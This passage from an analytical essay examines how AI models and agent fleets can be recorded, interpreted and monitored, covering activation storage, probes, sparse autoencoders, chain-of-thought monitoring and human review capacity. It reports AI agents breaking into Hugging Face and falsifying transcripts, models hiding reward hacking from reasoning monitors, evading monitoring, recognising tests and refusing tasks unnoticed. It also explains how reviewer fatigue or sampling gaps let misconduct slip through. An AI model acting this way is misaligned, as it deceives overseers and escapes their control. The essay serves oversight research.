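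A fuller record would also include the result of every step within each layer. These results come to about 293,000 numbers per token in each layer, or 74 megabytes per token across all the layers. Each layer also calculates, 128 times in parallel, how much attention to pay to every earlier token. Across all the layers, that adds about 32 kilobytes for each earlier token, so in a long text these numbers take up more space than the rest of the record. The finest level of detail is the individual multiplications, which involve all 405 billion weights.

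| Level of detail | Amount per token |
|---|---|
| The token itself | 17 bits |
| Main activations at every layer | 4.1 megabytes |
| Result of every step in every layer | 74 megabytes |
| The same, plus attention to 10,000 earlier tokens | 400 megabytes |
| Every individual multiplication | 810 gigabytes |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. Google does not publish its models' dimensions, and many requests go to small models, so assuming that a model of Llama's size processed all those tokens gives only an illustration. The text would have taken up about 92 terabytes a day, which fits on a handful of hard drives. The main activations would have taken up about 180 exabytes a day, some 70 times what the CMS detector produces before its trigger discards anything. In about six weeks,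 they would have filled all the storage installed in the world in 2021.

### Recomputing instead of storing

The text and the weights together determine the activations, so the activations add no entropy and nobody needs to store those 180 exabytes. The premise that the world cannot be compressed enough to store is therefore false for a language model's internal activity. A complete record consists of one copy of the weights (810 gigabytes for Llama) and about 17 bits per token.

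A model usually chooses its next token at random, according to a list of probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so anyone who keeps the seed can repeat the choices.

The same model often gives different answers to the same question even when no randomness is involved. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down both times. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round it up to 1,010.

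*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the problem to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

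He and colleagues rewrote the model's main operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the reproducible version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

An investigator often doesn't need exact reproduction. If the text was recorded, the investigator can feed it back to the model instead of generating it again. Rounding differences then cannot change the answer, and they usually change the activations only slightly. The changes can be larger in models that send each token to only some of their parts, because rounding can occasionally change which parts receive it.

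Replaying a text takes about as much arithmetic as processing it the first time. Replaying everything would therefore roughly double a provider's computing, while replaying one conversation in a thousand would add about 0.1 per cent. An overseer who thinks of a better test in 2027 can replay a conversation from 2026 and apply the test to its activations. Physicists at CMS can't do the same with collisions they have discarded.

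This works only if someone has kept the weights and an accurate copy of the text. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The evaluation organisation METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Replaying a falsified passage would produce activations for text the model never processed, so the operator needs to keep the original log where the agents cannot edit it.

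### A fully recorded chip

Even a perfect record may not explain how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from brain research to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and recorded them while the chip ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

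In one experiment, the researchers removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games. These transistors perform basic operations, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

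Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors did not directly set it. A method for finding the main patterns in the whole recording picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods showed how the chip carries out a program.

More data would not have helped, because the recording was already complete. However, the study tested only one set of methods, so it does not rule out understanding the chip from such a recording with other methods. Engineers understand the 6502 because they know what its larger units do, such as the one that adds numbers. A language model has no design document that lists its units, so researchers have to find them.

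### How hard it is to find the responsible parts

Many researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of neurons that produce a particular behaviour by themselves. They cannot check every possible group, because even a network of 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ of them. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can register about that many bits.

Cleverer methods face a different obstacle. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest such circuit is at least as hard as working out, from a list of which guests at a party know each other, whether some group of *k* guests all know one another. No known method does this quickly for every party.

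Any such party can be turned into a neural network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a working circuit of

*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons

exactly when *k* guests all know each other. For three guests, the circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the party puzzle, along with thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

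*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended this result to many other questions about circuits. Many of these questions remained hard even for networks with few layers, and approximate answers were often hard to compute too. The paper also identified some easier questions with useful answers. For example, a researcher can look for any circuit that works and includes at least one neuron it cannot work without, instead of looking for the smallest circuit.

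To find a working circuit with a short search, a researcher can put 1,000 neurons in a row and switch off the first 500. If the behaviour survives, the researcher switches off more, and if it fails, switches some back on, halving the number each time. After about ten tests, the researcher has a circuit that works but fails if the next neuron in the row is also switched off. The circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, but it gives the researcher a place to intervene.

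The proofs are limited mainly to multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that forms a large part of most language models, and to the worst case. Training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse. In the blog post *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative halves of neurons' ranges) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. thezvi calls the work important but warns against comparing the figure directly with an earlier one of 1.7 per cent, and argues that it does not mean researchers will soon understand models completely.

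An overseer may not need the smallest circuit. But Adolfi and colleagues also found that a circuit can match the whole network on every input a researcher has tried and still differ from it on others. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rule out rare, dangerous behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also compress the activations into something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people recognise.

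Suppose a dictionary for one of Llama's layers has about a million features, and 100 of them are active for a typical token. Identifying each active feature takes 20 bits and recording its strength takes perhaps 16, so the record for one token takes up 450 bytes. The original activations for that token at that layer take up about 33 kilobytes, or about 70 times as much.

Finding the active features at one layer means comparing the activations with every entry in the dictionary, which takes about 17 billion multiplications. That adds 4 per cent to the computing needed to run Llama. Doing this at all 126 layers would take more than five times as much computing as running the model.

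Building the dictionaries also takes a lot of data. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of these tools for its Gemma 3 models. The company said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters (the tools' own weights) to make it. CMS produces that much unfiltered data in about an hour.

The dictionaries have been less informative than researchers hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that could also respond to vaguely religious text or to text with no clear connection to religion. Different teams also got different dictionaries from the same model. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes sparse autoencoders as the company's earlier focus. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for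 Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the company's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

### Probes that read and discard

A linear probe measures one property of a model's activations and discards the other information in them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activations are (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in this list and adds the results. Activations of (1, 0.2, 0.4) score 0.8 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.94, while activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08. In practice, researchers also use examples without cats, so that the probe's numbers reflect how the two groups differ.

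A probe on one of Llama's layers needs 16,384 multiplications per token, compared with 405 billion for the model, so it can check every token with almost no extra computation. It can record a single number or raise an alarm without storing the activations. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists research on probes for deception and persuasion, among other things.

A probe, like a pressure gauge, doesn't need a full record, but it measures only the quantity someone built it to measure. It may therefore miss misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, though an overseer can build a new probe later and run it on replayed text.

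False alarms are a more immediate problem. If a probe checked 43 trillion tokens a day and wrongly flagged one in a billion, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms daily. A provider can reduce this number by averaging scores over a whole conversation, but the average may hide a brief warning sign.

### Translating activations into text

Probes require researchers to know what they are looking for, but a newer method describes activations in ordinary language without a guiding question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first copy receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a description. The second receives only that description and produces a reconstruction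 of the activations. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Nobody knows whether the missing 20 to 40 per cent contains anything important for safety.

The method has helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

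The descriptions can also reveal that a model has recognised a test. Yampolskiy worries about this because such a model might change its behaviour. In 10 of the 16 sets of test conversations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the descriptions pointed to such awareness in more than 5 per cent of conversations. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The descriptions also pointed to awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

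No one can check directly what the model had recognised. But the rate fell or stayed level when researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they adjusted the activations towards those typical of a test. These results suggest that the descriptions reflect something real.

The descriptions also contain mistakes. A description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. What the descriptions reveal also depends on the layer. In a test on a model with a hidden goal, descriptions from just before the middle layer revealed the goal, but those from two thirds of the way up did not.

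The main obstacle to using the method everywhere is the amount of computation it needs. A copy of the model, as large as the original, writes about 500 tokens for each description. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer therefore means writing five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full, and suggest that sparse autoencoders or probes might work at a larger scale.

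The table compares the methods for one layer of a model of Llama's size.

| Method | Stored per token | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the activations | 33 kilobytes | Almost none |
| Sparse autoencoder | 450 bytes | 4% |
| Probe | 2 bytes or less | 0.000004% |
| Translation into text | About 1 kilobyte | 50,000% |
| Replay when needed | 17 bits | About 100% of the text replayed |

Sampling tokens saves money but can miss relevant passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens from each response to look for test awareness. In one test, where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, the descriptions flagged fewer conversations than the written text did, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. If a passage makes up 1 per cent of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about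 60 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in a similar direction to Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly works on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

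### Written reasoning as a summary

The easiest way to follow a model's thinking is to read what it writes. Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this text carries at most 17 bits, compared with 33 million bits in Llama's main activations, so the text is an extremely compressed summary of the computation.

A short summary can still be enough, since a few words can show that a model is about to break into a server. According to Henry, OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running during the July incident, would have caught the early signs more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

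Text has another advantage on hard problems. Information moves only upwards through a model's layers, even when it passes from one token to the next, so Llama can do at most 126 layers of calculation in a row before it has to write a token. That token goes back in at the bottom and makes another 126 possible. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it, although the model could in principle write it in a misleading form. The need to write reasoning down may explain why, as thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's latest large model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks as a result.

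Training can make the summary less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the automated grader could see the model's reasoning. The run penalised "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

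Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and the number rose by the same 26 per cent. At first, a monitor that read the reasoning could have found 89 hacks and missed the 11 that the reasoning didn't mention. By the end, it could have found 80 of 126 and missed 46. The monitor would have reported slightly fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

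The model left out the words "this is a shortcut" because training had discouraged them, not because bandwidth was limited. A longer chain of thought or a larger archive would not have recovered this information, but the model's activations might. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as a reason to develop ways of reading activations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

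### Reasoning without text

A model could also reason at length without producing any text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, tested a model that feeds its final activations back in as its next input instead of first turning them into a token. In a model of Llama's width, each step would pass on 262,144 bits instead of 17, about 15,000 times as many.

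Without the summary, overseers would have no guarantee that long reasoning passes through a form people can read. They would have to use probes, autoencoders and translations, which are less reliable than text that a model has no incentive to falsify.

Reasoning that isn't written out as tokens could still be replayed in principle, because the weights and the input would determine every step. But a small rounding difference could grow from step to step until the replay no longer matched the original. Replaying a written chain of thought avoids this because each recorded token corrects any rounding differences in the text before the next one, much as new observations keep a weather centre's picture of the atmosphere accurate. Without those tokens, the operator would need either inference that is reproducible bit for bit or a copy of the activations stored at regular intervals. Storing the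 activations fed into every step, at 33 kilobytes a step, would take about 33 megabytes for a thousand steps, which is practical for a single investigation but not for every conversation.

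## A fleet of AI agents: how much people can review

Storing everything a fleet of AI agents writes is cheap, but finding enough people to read it is nearly impossible. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each writes a million tokens a day, including its reasoning and the commands it sends to its tools. At 17 bits per token, the fleet writes about 21 gigabytes a day, so one large hard drive could hold more than a year of its output.

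The same output comes to 7.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything once would take about 62,500 full-time readers, or six for every agent. Much of the text would be code and error messages, which people read more slowly than prose. Even if the agents wrote only a tenth as much, the company would need more than 6,000 readers.

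### Automated filters and false alarms

A program can read every transcript and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose the fleet produces 100,000 transcripts a day and 10 of them contain serious misconduct. Suppose also that the program flags 95 per cent of the bad transcripts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Type of transcript | Number per day | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct | 10 | 9.5 |
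| Harmless | 99,990 | 1,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine, even though the filter classifies 99 per cent of all transcripts correctly. Harmless transcripts are so much more common than bad ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than genuine ones. Catching all ten bad transcripts would hardly change the proportion. To make half the flags genuine, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

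The filter still reduces the number of readers needed from 62,500 to about 630. If a second filter with the same error rates checked the flagged transcripts, it would leave about 19 a day, roughly half of them actually bad, and a dozen people could read those in full. Together, the filters would miss about one bad transcript a day. These estimates assume that the filters make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use similar language models, because both may misjudge the same transcripts.

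Anthropic carried out a search of this kind for cybersecurity incidents in which its models had access to the internet. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 80 years of full-time work. Claude reviewed them instead, and the search found only the four incidents the company already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it.

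### Reading a random sample

Like the triggers at the LHC, a filter can miss what its designers did not foresee, so reviewers also need to read some transcripts at random. If they read a share *f* of all transcripts, each bad one escapes with probability 1 − *f*. If there are *k* bad transcripts, all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

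| Number of bad transcripts | Chance of catching one with 1% review | Chance with 10% review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Reading 1 per cent of the fleet's output would take about 625 people. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a habit that agents had repeated 300 times, but only a 1 per cent chance of finding a catastrophic act that happened once. On average, a habit would occur about 100 times before they found it. That may be acceptable if the agents are skipping tests on their code, but not if they are deleting customers' records.

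The formula assumes that reviewers recognise misconduct whenever they read it. If they notice only half of it, the chance of discovering the repeated misconduct falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The formula also assumes that the bad acts are in different transcripts. If one agent committed all 300 acts in a single transcript, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. The company also has to choose the sample in a way that agents cannot predict, or they could behave well only when their transcripts will be reviewed.

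### What laboratories monitor

Anthropic uses language models to monitor how its own staff and systems use Claude, and it samples some kinds of traffic far more heavily than others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the sampled shares shown in the table. The last column applies the sampling formula to them, assuming random sampling.

| Internal traffic at Anthropic | Share monitored | Repetitions needed for a 95% chance that the monitor sees one |
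|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other responses with extended reasoning that involve tools | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 15,000 |

The monitor may also misinterpret what it receives. In the first and third rows, it gets only the model's response, without the request, so it may not be able to tell whether a user asked for something unusual. A second automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. According to ai.rud.is, the monitoring also doesn't cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable it. In another risk report, Anthropic says it hopes to improve the coverage.

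OpenAI described a similar system for its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The monitor rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts the company's safety and security staff to possible problems. It covered tens of millions of agent transcripts in about five months. Even a review this quick can come too late, because an agent can do a lot of damage before an interaction ends. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have the monitor check actions before they take effect.

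Monitoring can also fail because someone misconfigures it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through platforms for collecting human feedback, and a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags. The transcripts were still stored, so Anthropic could check for harm afterwards, though up to a year too late to prevent any. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned them with Claude Sonnet 5, and that staff audited 62 high-risk conversations by hand and found no misuse that had given attackers practical help. The danger here came from users rather than agents, but the operator of a fleet of agents could make the same mistake.

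People can also overlook what an agent fails to do. Webull reports a case in Anthropic's alignment research in which Claude agents refused parts of a task, and their operators learned of the refusals only through a manual review three days later.

### Approving actions in advance

To stop a catastrophic act, someone or something has to check it before it happens. Reviewers could concentrate on irreversible actions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises an Anthropic study in which 0.8 per cent of the tool calls that agents made through the company's public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the example fleet made 10 million tool calls a day and the same proportion were irreversible, people would have to approve 80,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, this would take 83 full-time staff, far fewer than 62,500, but each would have to make 960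 decisions a day without becoming careless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled what happens when reviewers become careless. Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be difficult, and labelled each one safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. A program called a guard gave each action a risk score and sent the risky ones to a reviewer.

People may not agree on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and label the actions in each role. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because a model played all three reviewers, human reviewers might agree more or less.

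In the fatigue model, a reviewer makes no mistakes up to some capacity, and then each further action lowers the chance of a correct decision by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 actions would have a 60 per cent chance of judging the 45th correctly. Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the guard sends the reviewer too few actions or too many.

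| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions are enough to give the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success. If the guard sends only 26 per cent, the reviewer does not tire until there are about 100 routine actions.

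Turan says that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. They also depend on having a single reviewer who never rests. If five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each shared the 125 actions, none of them would tire, and in this model sending every action for review would catch all the dangerous ones. The model therefore shows the danger of overloading each reviewer, but gives no reason for a company with enough staff to review less.

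### Claims that review must fall behind

Hiring may not keep up if fleets grow quickly. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) compares the time reviewers have with their workload, which is the number of items multiplied by the time each takes to review. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and reviewing capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. At 30 per cent annual growth with no other hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. The filter in the fleet example cut the reading by 99 per cent, but if the fleet's output doubled every year, people would be back to the original amount in under seven years.

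Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents when they have less time per application. A company that owns its agents, by contrast, controls the volume and can run fewer of them. The mathematics allows this, though competition may make the company reluctant. Automated review could also grow as fast as the fleet, but Naito objects that an unreliable checker needs checking too.

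*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how approval can become a ritual. A reviewer who has no time to read an agent's code may check only whether the automated tests passed. Adding more tests can make this worse, because reviewers reassured by a longer list of passes see even less reason to read the code. The approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

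They argue that this must happen once agents produce decisions sufficiently faster than people can verify them, but they don't estimate how much faster, and their examples are schematic. They also assume an organisation requires a person to approve every decision separately. As a remedy, they propose dropping that requirement and making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system that produces them.

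Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, also list oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene among the ways a fleet could fail. The boldest version of the claim is in Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*. They cite Ashby's law of requisite variety and conclude that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their condition for successful oversight is

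human variety × amplification ≥ agent variety,

where amplification includes tools such as automated triage and summaries. They reason that the variety of agents' behaviour grows very rapidly with the number of agents and tools, while a person's variety stays fixed.

Telukunta and colleagues call the inequality a testable engineering condition and want companies to check it before deploying agents. But they derive it without measured values for human variety, amplification or agent variety. Their three empirical studies instead cover the kinds of failure in documented incidents, the features of 22 tools and the maturity of 35 deployments.

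They also write the condition in terms of entropy, and in that form it can never fail. With *H*(*O*) for the entropy of the oversight system and *H*(*A*) for that of the agents' behaviour, it is

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*).

The right-hand side is the information that the overseer's state carries about the agents, and a system can't carry more information than its own entropy. The inequality therefore holds even when the overseer is asleep and both sides are zero, so we can't conclude from it that people are unable to oversee agents.

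The variety an overseer needs also depends on the goal. Agents can produce a vast number of different transcripts, but an overseer who only wants to keep them from deleting backups can treat nearly all transcripts alike, and can remove the agents' permission to delete anything without having to read a single transcript. A more open-ended goal, such as making sure agents always act in the company's interest, requires the overseer to distinguish between far more cases.

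A company could test its reviewers more directly by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers catch at different workloads. If they caught 95 per cent at 20 transcripts a day but only 60 per cent at 200, the company would know roughly when to hire more people or slow the agents down. As with the LHC's trigger, the result would apply only to the kinds of event that someone had thought to plant.

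### The slow chief executive

Even perfect reviewers would be slow compared with the agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, illustrates this in *Control Inversion* with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In Clark's retelling in *Import AI 435*, a 2025 newsletter, her staff mean well but can't keep waiting for her decisions, so they work around her until the company largely runs itself.

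Aguirre's argument combines her limited capacity to take in information, the difference in speed, and the possibility that the company's goals diverge from hers. Limited capacity is already normal. The head of a company with 60,000 employees reads almost none of what they write and relies on summaries, audits and incentives.

*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Managers have always delegated work they lack the time or knowledge to do themselves. They stay in charge by setting limits, checking progress and remaining accountable for the result. When Nick Leeson's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the inquiry found that he had controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, and that his managers had failed to understand the business or act on warnings. It did not blame delegation itself.

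Slow checks can work alongside fast ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single action, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. A slow chief executive could handle systemic oversight and leave real-time oversight to automatic limits. An article on Understanding AI similarly predicts that generals will leave tactical decisions to machines and keep the strategic ones. A commenter replies that this assumes AI will not surpass generals at strategy too. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* notes that people who own software far better than they are at its task have not generally lost power as a result.

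These replies work best when harm builds up slowly enough for an audit to find it and when the people who write the summaries are not under investigation themselves. Both conditions may fail for AI agents. Spinellis points out that agents can make thousands of changes before a person completes one, that they can produce convincing work that is subtly wrong, and that they are less likely than a conscientious employee to object to a bad instruction. He recommends giving them tasks with limited, reversible effects and objective checks.

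Some of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Aguirre requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set its boundaries, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that the gap in speed and complexity would make this impossible or meaningless even if the system shared our goals. Chin and colleagues require only that a controller reliably achieves its goals. A chief executive whose fast company reliably did what she wanted would pass their test but fail Aguirre's. Aguirre's five requirements also need very different amounts of information. Shutting a system down could take a single command, as long as it does not resist, while understanding all its decisions could take more reading than anyone has time for.

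### METR's review of the July 2026 break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to rely on summaries that AI agents wrote about other AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed the records for METR over six days at OpenAI, and describe the review in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators received around 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message-board entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

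If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years. The investigators instead gave the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, a rate at which 1.3 billion tokens take just over three minutes. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

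The analysis agents still produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were difficult because individual messages and lines of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain.

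The agents were also too charitable. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make the deception clear, and a second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had the approval of other agents on the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol was auditing a break-in that it had taken part in, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A different model might have been more independent, although it could also have made mistakes.

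Small random samples helped answer questions about the whole group. To check whether their collection of transcripts was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If every message in a sample of that size had a match, there would be 95 per cent confidence that less than 3 per cent of all messages lacked one. In another sample, 9 of 30 transcripts showed an agent doing work that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. With so few transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent, but the sample is enough to show that the pattern was common.

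Sampling could not rule out rare or well-hidden acts. The search for falsified transcripts, for example, missed several that the investigators found in other ways. They saw no agent successfully erase records, but a successful erasure might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues are therefore less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident, though they say they could not have done a comparable investigation in the same time without AI. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has said that a full investigation, including such causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

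Reviewers might have found enough to raise an alarm by reading far less. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. A random check of 1 per cent of all running agents would then have had about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. By the time 700 agents had joined the attack, the chance would have been over 99.9 per cent.

OpenAI did get an early warning from a much coarser signal. On 4 July, agents put so much traffic through an internal server that it failed, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the server. On 7 July it approved a restart, and by 8 July agents were using the new server to message each other.

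## A data centre under an AI treaty: checking the boundary instead of the interior

Proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI deliberately rely on coarse signals, like the overloaded server that alerted OpenAI. No such agreement exists yet. Under one, inspectors would mostly check what enters and leaves a rival country's data centres, because they could not follow every computation inside and the rival would not let them try.

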